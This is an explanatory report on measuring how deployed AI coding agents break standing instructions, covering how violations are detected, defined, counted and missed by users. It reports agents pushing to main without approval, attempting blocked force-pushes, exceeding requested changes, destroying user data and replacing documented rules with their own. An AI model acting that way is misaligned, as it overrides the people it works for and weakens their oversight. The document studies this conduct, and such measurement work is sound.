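# Measuring whether deployed AI agents follow their instructions

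## How an agent's violation comes to be counted

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act, such as by editing files, running commands or sending messages. It works over many steps, choosing each one based on the result of the last. A deployed agent does this for real users on real work rather than on test problems. People who regularly use agents give them standing instructions, which are rules meant to hold across tasks, such as "run the tests before every commit" or "don't email customers without asking me". Agents sometimes break these rules. A violation is counted only if it leaves evidence and a person or program checks that evidence, identifies the violation and records it. Many counts depend entirely on a user happening to notice the violation.

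Much of the research concerns coding agents, whose users keep unusually good records, so most of the examples here come from programming.

### Agents, standing instructions and traces

Users work with an agent in sessions, each running from the user's first message to the last. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, explains that every session begins with a fresh context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time. Anything the user explained in an earlier session is lost unless something carries it over. An instruction file can do this. It is a plain text file that the software around the model loads into the context window.

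Claude Code looks for instruction files named CLAUDE.md in several places. Administrators can install one for a whole organisation, and individual users cannot switch it off. A user can keep a personal file for all their projects, a project file shared with the team, and a local file for private preferences within one project. Files in subfolders load only when the agent reads something in those subfolders. Many other agents use a file called AGENTS.md. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists five AI code editors that each keep rules in their own folder. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) cites a figure of more than 60,000 public code repositories with instruction files.

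Where a rule is written affects the count of violations, because an agent that never loaded a rule can follow it only by chance. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md and ignores AGENTS.md, so a team that writes its rules only in AGENTS.md has to add a link or an import line for Claude Code to load them.

Loading a rule does not enforce it. Anthropic calls the files that hold these rules "context, not enforced configuration", meaning that their text influences what the model does but cannot block an action. To rule an action out, a user needs a permission setting or a hook, a small program that runs before a tool call and can refuse it.

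People often write these rules down because something went wrong. Anthropic advises adding a line when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, or when the user types the same correction as in the last session. In a survey of 99 practitioners by Cai and colleagues, 77.78% reported that they change rules mainly to correct the AI's errors, typically by adding a prohibition. But among 1,540 rule changes that the same team studied in open-source projects, the most common reasons were expansions of context (29.17%) and enrichments (26.59%). Developers may remember the irritating failures best, or the change history may rarely record the failure that prompted a new rule.

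*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) describes a six-week ledger of failures by the agents that maintain the author's personal repository. His policy required a written rule or an automatic check for any mistake that could plausibly recur. Of 118 failures, 23 led to a new or edited rule and 38 to executable code. For the other 57, he only corrected the affected document.

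Rule files consist partly of rules that people wrote after noticing an agent fail. If nobody notices a failure, nobody writes a rule against it, and the agent violates no written instruction when it repeats the failure. A count of violations therefore leaves out these failures.

The main evidence for counting violations is the trace, the stored record of a session. It contains the user's messages, the agent's replies, its tool calls and their outputs, and the model's reasoning if the software keeps it. A trace can include the exact command an agent ran and the server's response, but it does not include approval a user gives in person or a file the user repairs by hand without mentioning it. Exported logs can also leave out tool calls and the files under discussion, a problem Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) encountered in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*.

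### From the event to the count

A user might write in the project file, "Never push to main without my approval." Anthropic's documentation includes a nearly identical sample rule. Software teams commonly keep their code in Git, a system that records every change. They work on parallel copies called branches, and main is usually the branch they build the product from. Pushing uploads changes to the shared server, where colleagues can download them and automated systems sometimes deploy them.

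When an agent pushes a bug fix to main without asking, six things have to go right before the push is included in a count of violations.

1. The instruction applies. Suppose the user had typed "ship it" an hour earlier. Anyone who reads that as approval will conclude that there was no violation, and the event is out at once. The same happens if the team's main branch bears the older name "master" and the person counting takes the rule literally.
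2. The agent breaks it. That sounds clear-cut, but the server may refuse the push because the team has protected the branch. Someone who counts unapproved changes on main will find none, though the agent did try. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi ran a guard program that stopped all four force-pushes (pushes that overwrite shared history) that his agents attempted. A search of the shared history would have found none of the four.
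3. The breach leaves evidence. The change stays in the history of main, but often under the user's own name, since the agent works through the user's account. Only the trace separates it from a push that the user made, and the trace may sit on one laptop or be gone already. The missing approval is harder still to establish. Its evidence is the absence of a message, which convinces only if the trace is complete.
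4. Someone or something examines the evidence. The fix works, the tests pass, and nobody has a reason to open the history. Sharma points out that agents can edit faster than people can review, and that departures from a required workflow can stay latent until later stages.
5. The examiner recognises the breach. A colleague who scrolls past the change may know nothing of the rule, particularly if it sits in the user's personal file. The user may have forgotten it, or may assume that they did click "yes" at some point. Programs miss things too: the guard in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository searched for a destructive Git command by its usual wording, and failed to match the same command with an extra option in the middle.
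6. Someone or something records it. The user spots the push, types "don't do that again", moves the change to another branch and gets on with the day. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi concedes that minor mistakes he corrected in chat in just this way are absent from his ledger.

Moderate losses at several steps add up to a large one. Suppose a company's agents break the push rule 100 times in a quarter (the numbers are invented). Ninety of these violations leave usable evidence. People look at the evidence for 45 of them, recognise 30 as violations, and record 20. No step loses more than half of the violations that reach it, but the noticing probability, which is the chance that a person notices and records a violation, is only 20%.

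### Human-triggered and automated detection

Under human-triggered detection, a violation is counted only if a person notices it and reports or records it. Complaints, incident reports and personal ledgers all work this way. People tend to look when something has gone wrong, so a prohibited push to main is more likely to be counted if it broke the product than if it did no harm.

An automated detector examines every trace it receives, whether or not anyone complained. For the push rule, it could search each trace for a push to main and then look for an earlier message in which the user approved it. Some rules need only a simple comparison. One check Sharma describes intercepts each command as the agent issues it and compares it with a project's ban on a particular build command. Other rules, such as a ban on one component accessing another's stored data, need judgement. For these, Sharma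 uses an LLM judge, a language model prompted to decide whether the agent's change follows the rule.

Even when a program reads the traces, detection is not automated in this sense if it depends on a person objecting first. Tang and colleagues ran a language model over 20,574 coding sessions, but counted a failure only where the developer had pushed back in the conversation.

An automated detector mostly helps with the fourth and sixth steps, examination and recording. It cannot examine a trace that no one kept, and it makes its own recognition errors. For example, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's guard blocked a harmless documentation edit because the text quoted a forbidden command.

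How much the act of looking matters shows in the same ledger. On 14 October 2026 its owner ran two automated audits of his documentation. They turned up 38 out-of-date statements, which he entered as 35 failures, nearly a third of the six-week total. Nothing suggests that the agents had a bad day. His own comment is that recorded counts "depend on how hard I looked". (These were stale documents and not broken instructions; only four of the 118 entries were rule violations.)

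Counts that depend on a person noticing a violation have become less reliable in 2026 because people watch less of what agents do. Since 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans have run by default without asking the user to approve each action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In June, before that change, a quarter of interactive sessions already started with the permission prompts bypassed. Agents are also doing more work. They started over 40% of the pull requests (proposed code changes) on GitHub in September, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub figures reported in Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU cores*.

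The approval prompts may not have caught many violations. Users approved 97% of them, and Anthropic suspects that many clicked through by reflex, though most of the commands were probably safe anyway. A program now reviews the actions instead, but it is meant to catch actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It may well stop a reckless push, but breaking a rule about test order or commit messages falls outside that scope. Users used to see the command before it ran, and now they see the result, if they look at all.

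### The two-by-two table

For any method of detecting violations, human or automated, each case can be classified by whether a violation happened and whether the method counted one. Suppose the push rule applied on 1,000 occasions and the agent broke it on 100 of them. People recorded 20 of those violations. They also recorded as violations five pushes that a user had approved and then forgotten about.

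| | Violation | No violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Not recorded | 80 | 895 | 975 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

This table gives three measures. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real violations that the detector flags (or that people record, in a human-triggered system), here 20 out of 100, or 20%. Specificity is the share of cases without a violation that the detector leaves unflagged, here 895 out of 900, or 99.4%. Precision is the share of flags that are real violations, here 20 out of 25, or 80%.

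Suppose an automated detector checks the same 1,000 occasions and flags 85 of the 100 violations, but also wrongly flags 45 of the 900 other cases. Sensitivity rises to 85%. Specificity drops to 95%, which is still high, but precision falls to 65% because 45 of the 130 flags are mistakes. People counted 25 violations and the detector counts 130, when the true number is 100. Anyone who knows a detector's error rates can correct for them, but the raw count from a better detector can still be wrong, in this case too high instead of too low.

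Precision also depends on how common violations are. If the agent had broken the rule only ten times, a detector with the same sensitivity and specificity would produce eight or nine correct flags and about 50 false ones, so its precision would be roughly 15%.

The owner of a human-triggered ledger starts with only the total of this table's top row, 25. They can review those entries and find that 20 were genuine, which gives the precision, but the review can't reveal the 80 violations that nobody recorded. To measure sensitivity, someone has to search the cases that the ledger leaves out, or test the detector on material where the answers are already known.

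Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested his documentation audit in the latter way, against a key of 47 statements he knew were outdated. A single run with the best of three models found about half of them on average. Yet at least 93% of the audit's findings were correct in every run on every model, so a reader who checked only the findings would have thought the audit nearly flawless. The runs also found nine outdated statements that were missing from the key.

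## Defining a violation and choosing the denominator

The two-by-two table requires each occasion to be classed as either a violation or not. Two careful people reading the same trace can disagree about which it is, because most standing instructions are one line long and don't specify when they apply or what would satisfy them. Whoever counts the violations has to settle those points first and also choose a denominator, the number to divide the violations by. The same few violations can give a rate of 2% or 13%, depending on that choice.

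### Turning a sentence into a countable rule

Instruction files contain rules alongside other kinds of statements. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of these files, found at least one rule in 98.2% of instruction sets, but on average only 52.6% of a repository's statements were rules. The rest described the project or pointed to commands and documents. People agreed only 82–83% of the time on whether a statement was a rule or a description. For example, "Our documentation is in British English" could be either, and only someone who reads it as a rule will count violations of it.

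Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, kept only instructions that were explicit (stated directly in the file), actionable (prescribing a concrete behaviour) and observable (checkable in the files the agent produced or changed, without guessing its intent). "Think before you edit" is not observable in this sense. Such a filter makes a count repeatable, but it excludes some instructions, which the agent may follow better or worse than the rest.

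An instruction that passes the filter still has gaps. The table below shows one way to fill them for two instructions. (A commit saves a set of changes to the project's history.) Another team could reasonably choose differently, as long as it wrote down its choices before counting.

| | "Never push to main without my approval" | "Run the tests before every commit" |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | The agent sends a push to the team's main branch, whatever the branch is called | The agent commits a change to code |
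| What breaks it | No approval before the push, even if the server refuses the push | No full test run between the last edit and the commit |
| Exceptions | None | Commits that touch only documentation |
| Who may waive it | The user, in writing, in the same session | The user, in writing, in the same session |
| What a waiver covers | One push of the change under discussion | The next commit |
| Later messages | The user's newest message on the subject replaces older ones until the session ends | The same |
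| Conflicts | The organisation's file outranks the user, and the user outranks the project file | The same |

The count of violations also depends on whether a rule applies to an agent that never read it. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) gave four coding agents issues to fix in open-source repositories whose maintainers have rules about AI-written contributions. Working unaided, the agents committed 248 violations, 242 of them without opening the file that held the rule. The researchers counted all 248, which suits a maintainer who wants to know whether contributions respect the rules. Someone who wants to know whether agents obey instructions they have read would count only the other six.

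The definition of a violation must limit each waiver to a specific change and period. Otherwise, if "ship it" counts as approval, saying it once on Monday will excuse every push that week.

In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had one of their test agents handle later messages by treating all the user's requests so far, combined, as the specification. Where requests conflict, the agent carries out the parts that are clear and feasible and says what it left undone. Two coders could apply this rule consistently. But the rule doesn't let a newer message cancel an older one, so if a user writes "from now on, just push", the coder has a permanent conflict.

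How the definition ranks conflicting instructions can determine the whole result. Some of the repositories that Yang and colleagues used ban AI contributions outright, so the agent's task of contributing conflicted with the repository's rule. In 118 unaided runs, no agent declined because of the ban, and the researchers reported 0% compliance. If the user's request outranked the repository's rule, the same runs would contain no violations of the ban. The researchers' ranking is defensible, since maintainers decide what their project accepts, but readers need to know about it. Where there is no agreed ranking, it is safer to exclude conflicting cases from both the violations and the denominator and to report their number separately.

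### Prohibitions and duties

When an agent breaks a prohibition, the act usually appears in the trace, but an omitted duty may leave nothing there. Counting omissions therefore requires a list of the occasions when the duty fell due, made without reference to whether the agent performed it. For the test rule, the commits supply that list, and a coder can look for a test run before each one. "Tell me if the task turns out bigger than we thought" has no such marker. A coder has to judge from the whole trace whether the task grew, and an agent that failed to notice will have written nothing about it.

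*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) could count omissions exactly, because the program that generated its tests tracked which steps were due. It counted an omission when the agent was asked about a due step and the step ended without a valid execution. In some cases the agent caused the omission by declining in prose or entering a wrong work-order number. In others the agent made the correct entry and the enforcement software wrongly rejected it. Even with a perfect list of omissions, evaluators would therefore need to check the cause of each one before calling it a violation, and no such list exists for deployed agents.

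Incomplete traces cause the most trouble when the alleged violation is a failure to act. Tang and colleagues used a second model pass to check 29,896 candidate failures, and it rejected 13,778 of them for lack of support. In 36% of the rejected records, the agent was said to have not carried out a task, but its tool calls might have been missing from the log. In another 13%, the session had ended before the agent could finish. An instruction to do something therefore needs a deadline. Coders can check a deadline such as "before every commit", but they will disagree about whether an agent broke "keep the changelog up to date" if its session ended before it made an update.

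Compliance with a prohibition can be hard to observe. An agent that submits nothing to a repository with an AI ban may have respected the ban, or it may have failed to solve the problem. Yang and colleagues counted a run as compliant only if the agent said it was declining because of the policy, and they classed a silent non-contribution as neither compliance nor violation. They were more lenient with rules that require checks before submission. A check counted even if it failed, and an agent violated the rule only if it ran none of the required checks. When their judge returned "uncertain", they scored the run as non-compliant. These choices are all reasonable, but each affects the measured rate.

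Prohibitions and duties also deserve separate figures because agents seem to handle them differently. In the unaided runs, the four agents' compliance ranged from 4% to 92% for the duty to run checks and from 17% to 40% for the duty to disclose AI assistance. Every agent scored 0% on rules that demanded restraint, either by refusing the work or by leaving a critical step to a human. (Thirty runs without a success are still consistent with a true rate as high as 11.6%, and the human-handoff figures rest on only nine or ten runs per agent.) *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar difference between instructions to produce something, such as a fixed tag at the end of every response, and instructions to suppress something the model would do by default. It found that in long contexts, compliance weakens for instructions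 to suppress but persists for instructions to produce. The paper's term "omission constraint" refers to a prohibition, though it is easy to confuse with an omitted duty.

If agents do break prohibitions more readily than duties, a single pooled violation rate depends heavily on the mix of the two in the instruction file. The same agent will look more obedient to a team whose file has nine duties and one prohibition than to a team whose file has one duty and nine prohibitions.

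### Instructions and intentions

An agent can follow every word of an instruction and still not do what the user wanted. Tang and colleagues separated this failure from constraint violations in their codebook, the written definitions that their coders applied. A constraint violation means the agent did not follow something the developer had stated literally and visibly, while a misread intention means the request was open to interpretation and the agent misinterpreted it. For example, one developer asked "could we paginate?" and got a page that loads more content as the reader scrolls. The developer then asked how to get to the next page, so they had probably wanted page controls, but the agent had not broken any instruction.

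This distinction is hard to apply consistently. One of the study's own examples of a constraint violation is an agent whose infrastructure changes destroyed a project's user data. According to the record, the constraint "should have been inferred once user data loss became visible". By the codebook's wording, the first loss of data, however bad, seems to have broken no stated instruction.

Liu and colleagues argue that literal compliance is the wrong target. In their example, a shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks the agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the response was lost, so an agent that does exactly as asked will charge customers twice. The owner only partly understood the problem when writing the instruction, so the agent should treat it as evidence of what the task requires and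 look for further evidence in the project.

Two findings support this. In 100 real coding sessions, 56% of users' first instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary, and annotators judged that the agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later requirements from what had already appeared in the session. The annotators knew what each requirement turned out to be, which probably made it look easier to infer. The second finding comes from a benchmark of 64 tasks with five requirements each, in which a simulated user's opening message covers at most two. Eight frontier models' success rates fell by 53 to 67 percentage points when they got this message instead of the full specification. GPT-5.6-Sol's fell from 64.1% to 10.9%. The share of requirements the models met on their first submission was 16 to 34 points higher when they were told to treat the message as evidence than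 when they were told to execute it literally. The tasks were built to have large gaps, so we can learn little about ordinary work from the size of the drop, but its direction is believable.

The argument is persuasive for tasks but weaker for standing instructions, many of which are meant to limit how an agent pursues a task. An agent that treats "never push to main without my approval" as merely evidence of the user's wishes may conclude that the user would surely want this particular push. The same study contains a hint of this danger. The researchers audited 100 failed runs, and in 25 of them the main fault was that the agent had substituted its own rule for one the project documented.

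A count of violations also needs a fixed standard. Liu and colleagues provide one by setting five machine-checkable requirements for every task before the agent starts and scoring the agent on those. In deployment nobody has drawn up such a list, and a coder who tries to reconstruct what the user wanted will often be guessing. The workable course is to keep separate counts of broken instructions and of work that missed the user's purpose, and not to add them together. If a user's unstated wish later becomes a written rule, the first count should include violations of it only from that day on.

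### Sessions, attempts and opportunities

Suppose a team reviews 200 sessions. In 30 of them the agent pushed to the main branch, 50 times in all. Six of those pushes had no approval, and they occurred in four sessions. (The numbers are invented.)

| Denominator | Calculation | Rate | What the rate describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 4 ÷ 200 | 2% | How often a session contains an unapproved push |
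| Sessions with a push to main | 4 ÷ 30 | 13% | How often a session with pushes contains an unapproved one |
| Pushes to main | 6 ÷ 50 | 12% | How often a push lacks approval |

All three are correct. A manager can use the 2% to estimate how many of next month's sessions will contain a violation, if the work is similar. But the 2% is a poor measure of the agent's reliability, because the rule did not apply in 170 of the 200 sessions. If 120 of the 200 sessions included a push and the agent behaved as before, about 16 sessions would contain a violation and the rate would rise to 8%. If the team instead split the original work into 400 sessions and four of them still contained a violation, the rate would fall to 1%.

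The relevant-session and per-push rates are less affected by a change of routine, but they are based on fewer cases. With violations in 4 of 30 sessions, an exact 95% interval runs from about 4% to 31%. The per-push rate looks better supported than it is, because the six unapproved pushes occurred in four sessions and are not independent. An agent that wrongly believes it has standing approval will repeat the mistake over several pushes. The definition must also specify whether a push that fails because of a network error and is then retried counts once or twice.

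An opportunity is any occasion on which the rule applied and the agent could have followed or broken it. Pushes are a narrower category because they include only attempts. Suppose that the agent asked for approval ten more times, the user said no, and the agent held back. The agent complied with the rule on those ten occasions, but a count of pushes leaves them out. Including them gives 6 violations in 60 opportunities, or 10%. There may have been other moments when the agent could have pushed but neither tried nor asked, and nobody can list those with confidence. The list of opportunities is often clear for a duty, but for a prohibition, attempts plus recorded requests for permission may be the closest available count.

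*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) shows how much an agent's own choices affect violation rates. Its agents had to move every unlocked log file to an archive and never touch a locked one. Meanwhile, a background job kept locking and unlocking files, and announced which file it had changed but not whether that file was now locked. An eligible attempt was a command to move or delete a file that was still in the log folder, so the command would have worked if the file had been unlocked. A violation was an eligible attempt on a locked file. Over 500 test episodes, the small model Qwen3-8B committed 130 violations in 570 attempts (22.8%) when it answered directly, and 14 in 737 (1.9%) when it reasoned before each command. The reasoning agent made more attempts, so its lower rate did not come from acting less often.

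In another of their tests, the rate per attempt made a change that increased violations look like an improvement. They took 400 saved decision points and gave the model an accurate table of every file's lock and location, without letting it reason. Violations per attempt fell from 48.8% (21 of 43) to 31.7% (32 of 101). But the model tried to move files much more often, so the number of violations on the same 400 decisions rose from 21 to 32.

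For the full episodes, Mouseli and Moayedi also counted per opportunity, treating every file in the log folder at every turn as one opportunity. The reasoning agent still did better. Among files whose lock had never changed, it moved unlocked files over 100 times as often as locked ones, while the agent that answered directly moved them about nine times as often. Mouseli and Moayedi acknowledge that this denominator also depends on the agent's behavior. Archiving a file removes it from the folder, which leaves one fewer opportunity at every later turn.

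The saved decisions avoid the problem because every version of the agent faces the same 400. A team measuring a deployed agent rarely has a fixed set, but it can report violations per attempt alongside violations per 100 tasks assigned. Users control the number of tasks assigned, and the agent mostly can't change it. If one rate rises while the other falls, the agent has probably changed how often it attempts the action.

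Measuring compliance across many instructions also requires choosing how to average them. Voria and colleagues judged compliance on commits to which the instruction applied. An instruction that applied to no commits should stay out of the average, because counting it as followed would overstate compliance. Where the researchers could measure compliance, agents followed the instructions more often than not, but the results split sharply between instructions that agents followed consistently and those they essentially never followed. A single average therefore describes few instructions in either group. Part of that split may arise because an instruction with only one applicable commit can only score 0% or 100%. A mean over instructions also gives a rarely tested instruction the same weight as a constantly tested one. If an agent follows one instruction on all of 90 occasions and breaks another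 on all of 10, the mean over instructions is 50%, although the agent complied on 90% of occasions.

### Testing the definition with two coders

A written definition of a violation works if two people who apply it separately reach the same answers. In double coding, two coders label the same sample of traces without seeing each other's labels, then compare the results before discussing them. The sample should include traces that nobody has flagged, since the coders may disagree most about whether a violation occurred at all.

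Tang and colleagues had two researchers label 100 records of failures. Their labels matched exactly in 79% of cases for the form of the failure, 71% for its severity and 65% for its cause. With 100 records, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the gap between severity and cause may be due to chance. A record could also have more than one label for form or cause, and a partial overlap counted as disagreement. The researchers disagreed about whether a record showed a genuine failure in only 6 of 200 cases, but those records had already passed a filter for visible evidence, so the result shows little about how well people would agree on unfiltered traces.

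When two language models labelled the same set of episodes, they agreed on cause 60% of the time and on severity 68% of the time. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that the judgements are inherently hard. If so, using more or better coders will not raise agreement much. A conversation often shows that an agent did not follow a rule, but not whether it lost track of the rule or prioritised something else.

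If two coders find the same 100 violations but disagree about their causes, the total is still usable and only the breakdown by cause is in doubt. If one coder attributes 40 of the violations to forgotten context and the other attributes 25, a report that forgetting fell from 40% to 30% of violations may reflect only a change of coder. Merging the categories that coders confuse makes the breakdown less detailed but more reliable.

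Disagreement about whether a violation occurred is more serious, and the usual figures can hide it. Tang and colleagues report plain percentage agreement instead of Cohen's kappa, a statistic that discounts the agreement expected by chance, because kappa can drop steeply when one label dominates. Violations are usually rare, so anyone counting them faces the same choice. Suppose two coders each mark 5 of 100 pushes as violations, 3 of them the same. They agree on 96 of the 100 pushes. Chance agreement would be 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.5%, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.58. Their totals are identical and their percentage agreement is high, but both coders marked only 3 of the 7 pushes that either marked. For a rare violation, that overlap is the most informative of these figures and should appear next to the percentage.

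Coders can then find the part of the definition that allowed each disagreement, rewrite it and try again on fresh traces. Even small additions to a definition can change the results. When Tang and colleagues removed the list of grounds for rejecting a record from their checking prompt, the share of records accepted rose from 56% to 74%. Of the 30 newly accepted records they inspected by hand, 27 were false. Voria and colleagues applied a version of double coding to checking scripts, accepting a script only if it passed a minimum number of test cases and at least one independently generated script corroborated it.

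People will still disagree about some cases however often the definition is rewritten, and the published figure should show that disagreement. If a strict reading of "approval" gives nine unapproved pushes out of 50 and a generous one gives six, the rate is 12% to 18%. If nobody has recorded which reading the coder used, a fall from 17% to 14% the next quarter is no evidence that the agent has improved.

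## What people notice and what they miss

Tang and colleagues give the most detailed account of what people notice when they work with agents. They studied 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 public repositories and counted a failure only if the developer objected to it in the log.

### Failures that drew a complaint

SpecStory, a tool that saves chat histories among a project's files, supplied 14,789 of the sessions, dating from September 2024 to April 2026. The other 5,785 came from an early release of the collection described in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), for which developers agreed to publish their session logs. Neither source covers private company projects, and people who publish their logs are probably more enthusiastic about these tools than most.

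A language model, GPT-5.4, read each session as a whole, because a complaint in the eighth message may make sense only alongside an instruction in the third. It recorded each breakdown between developer and agent as an episode, with supporting quotations from the conversation. Its prompt excluded anything the agent did that drew no objection. A second pass checked the records and kept 16,118 of 29,896 (53.9%).

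About 39% of the discarded records, or some 5,300, failed this check because the model had criticised the agent, for example for taking an action nobody requested, but the developer had expressed no dissatisfaction in the log. Tang and colleagues attribute these records to the model's own standards for agent behaviour, which is surely right for many of them. But the check would also discard a real violation that the developer overlooked, because the log would contain no complaint about it.

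Two researchers reviewed 200 of the surviving records and judged 93% of them genuine (95% interval 89% to 96%). To check for missed episodes, two annotators also rated the procedure's results on 30 sessions. A session scored 2 if the procedure had captured every valid episode, 1 if the list was partly complete and 0 if valid episodes were missing. The mean was 1.77, which is what 23 complete sessions and 7 partly complete ones would give. The scale rates sessions rather than counting episodes, so this mean can't be read as a sensitivity of 88.5%. An episode also counted as valid only if the developer had visibly objected, so if an agent broke five rules in a session and the developer noticed none of them, an empty list would score 2.

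The most common failure was breaking an explicit constraint, which occurred in 38.33% of episodes. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them to stop. Others marked tasks as done without the required approval from the developer, and one turned a minimal database change into a full migration. Agents misread the developer's intentions in 26.95% of episodes and wrote faulty code in 17.82%. An episode could have more than one label. In 90.50% of episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust, while 11 of the 16,118 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse.

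The 38.33% is a share of complaints, so it does not measure how often agents broke the constraints they received or the share of sessions that contained a broken constraint.

Only 9.33% of episodes (1,504) had a visible resolution. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back. The developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%. The study's design keeps the self-correction figure low, because mistakes that an agent repairs before the developer objects normally don't enter the data. The outcome of the remaining 90.67% of episodes is unknown. Developers tend to say when something is still broken and to move on without comment when it works.

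Tang and colleagues also compared agents that work inside a code editor with agents that take requests at the command line, a text window for typing commands.

| | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|
| Median user messages per session | 3 | 5 |
| Episodes per user turn | 0.132 | 0.051 |
| Episodes with a broken constraint | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Episodes with faulty code | 22.89% | 8.49% |

Constraint violations make up a larger share of the episodes at the command line, yet developers there complained about them less often. Multiplying the rows gives roughly 4.3 broken constraints per 100 turns in editors and 2.5 at the command line. The gap is much wider for faulty code, with about 3.0 cases per 100 turns in editors and 0.4 at the command line.

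Better agents may explain part of this, since the command-line sessions are more recent, and Tang and colleagues caution that the two groups differ in their agents and tasks. But a sevenfold difference in faulty code seems too large for the agents alone to explain, particularly as command-line users tend to delegate broader tasks. Differences in attention may also contribute. Someone working in an editor has the changed code in front of them, while someone at the command line may look only at the result.

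Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user turn fell, while the share of episodes with a broken constraint rose. Agents may still have broken constraints less often. To use invented numbers, if episodes fell from 12 to 6 per 100 turns and the share with a broken constraint rose from 30% to 45%, episodes with a broken constraint would have fallen from 3.6 to 2.7 per 100 turns, while other failures would have fallen faster.

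The fall in the overall complaint rate is hard to interpret because command-line sessions, which have a lower complaint rate, became more common over the period. That shift would lower the average even if nothing else changed. The rise in the share of constraint violations is more reliable, because Tang and colleagues found it separately in editor and command-line sessions.

They also warn that some categories of failure are missed more often than others. A developer tends to speak up when the agent ignores an explicit rule, but may simply fix a small coding error in the editor. Constraint violations therefore probably make up less than the reported 38.33% of all failures, even though the study misses many of them too.

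### How often users push back

Baumann and colleagues measured pushback directly. In the Claude Code sessions from their September 2026 release, which contains almost 18,000 sessions overall, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back after it had finished in 45.7%, for a total of 50.2%. In the April 2026 release, which had less than a third as many sessions, the figures were 5% and 41%.

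Pushback, which appeared in half of all turns, is a much wider category than failure. It includes corrections, rejections and reports that something doesn't work. A user who writes "on second thought, skip the tests" counts as making a correction, even though the agent did nothing wrong. The labels are also rough. A small language model assigned them, and it agreed with the human answer on whether there was pushback in 79 of 100 test prompts, while two people labelling separately agreed on 94% of prompts.

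Users objected in 45.7% of turns, nine times the 0.051 episodes per turn that Tang and colleagues found at the command line, though more than two-thirds of their command-line sessions came from the earlier release of this same collection. The definitions account for much of the gap. Tang and colleagues required quoted evidence of a failure, left out cases where the developer had changed their mind, and recorded one episode per breakdown even if the developer complained several times. The two figures can therefore describe much the same sessions, and a pushback figure is of little use without its definition.

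Some of the worst sessions are missing from the collection because the logging tool publishes a session only if the user commits code from it. Baumann and colleagues estimate how much this could affect their 100-point rating of session success. If users had abandoned 10% of all sessions and each of those deserved a zero, the average would fall from 73.2 to 65.9.

Users of ordinary chatbots complain much less. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had a language model label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and it flagged some kind of failure in 62,557 of them. In 79% of the failures the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong, 12% were visible, and 9% were mixed, so a monitoring system that relied on complaints would have missed most of them.

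Users may still have noticed the other seven-eighths. In 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message, so they had no later chance to object, and someone who saw that the answer was useless may just have closed the window. Among conversations with several user messages, the invisible share drops to 50%. Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the old prompts. Failures fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most were still invisible, but the design almost guaranteed that, because no user replied to the new answers.

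In a comparison of subject areas, visible failures were most over-represented in software development, where users are often experts and can run the code to see whether it works. Nearly everything known about agents' violations comes from programmers, so people who use agents for correspondence or research may well notice a smaller share of violations than the coding studies suggest.

### Why people miss violations

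Users often don't read what the agent produced. In 41% of the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code. A scan for known types of security weakness found 0.47 new instances per 1,000 lines in those sessions, compared with 0.15 where the person and agent wrote the code together and 0.12 where the person wrote all of it. Yet users pushed back about equally often in all three kinds of session. Users who were reading the code closely would probably have objected more often where it had more weaknesses.

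They objected most often in two kinds of work, at 74% of prompts. One was building user interfaces, where anyone can see a misplaced button. The rate may also be high because agents are worse at interfaces. Still, complaints probably do more to enforce an instruction about how a page should look than one about how the agent should store passwords.

Many users approve the agent's actions by habit. According to Anthropic's March 2026 post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, a little below the 97% the company reported in August. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so distinguishing habit from judgement requires testing users with requests they should refuse.

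In an experiment commissioned by Anthropic, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, although approving it would not run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

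This is one of the few measurements of how often people notice bad actions in which the true number of bad actions is known. But the testers were working in an artificial environment and had less to lose than on their own projects. Anthropic was also promoting an alternative, an automatic reviewer that blocked 89% of the same commands. And a clearly dangerous command should be easier to spot than a commit that skipped the tests, so careful owners might catch more dangerous commands than the testers did and still miss many violations of house rules.

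The decline over a session matches older research on computer warnings. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that people pay less attention to such warnings the more often they see them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that someone who keeps approving an agent's actions may be tired or under pressure to deliver, so repeated approval is weak evidence that they trust the agent or are content with what it does.

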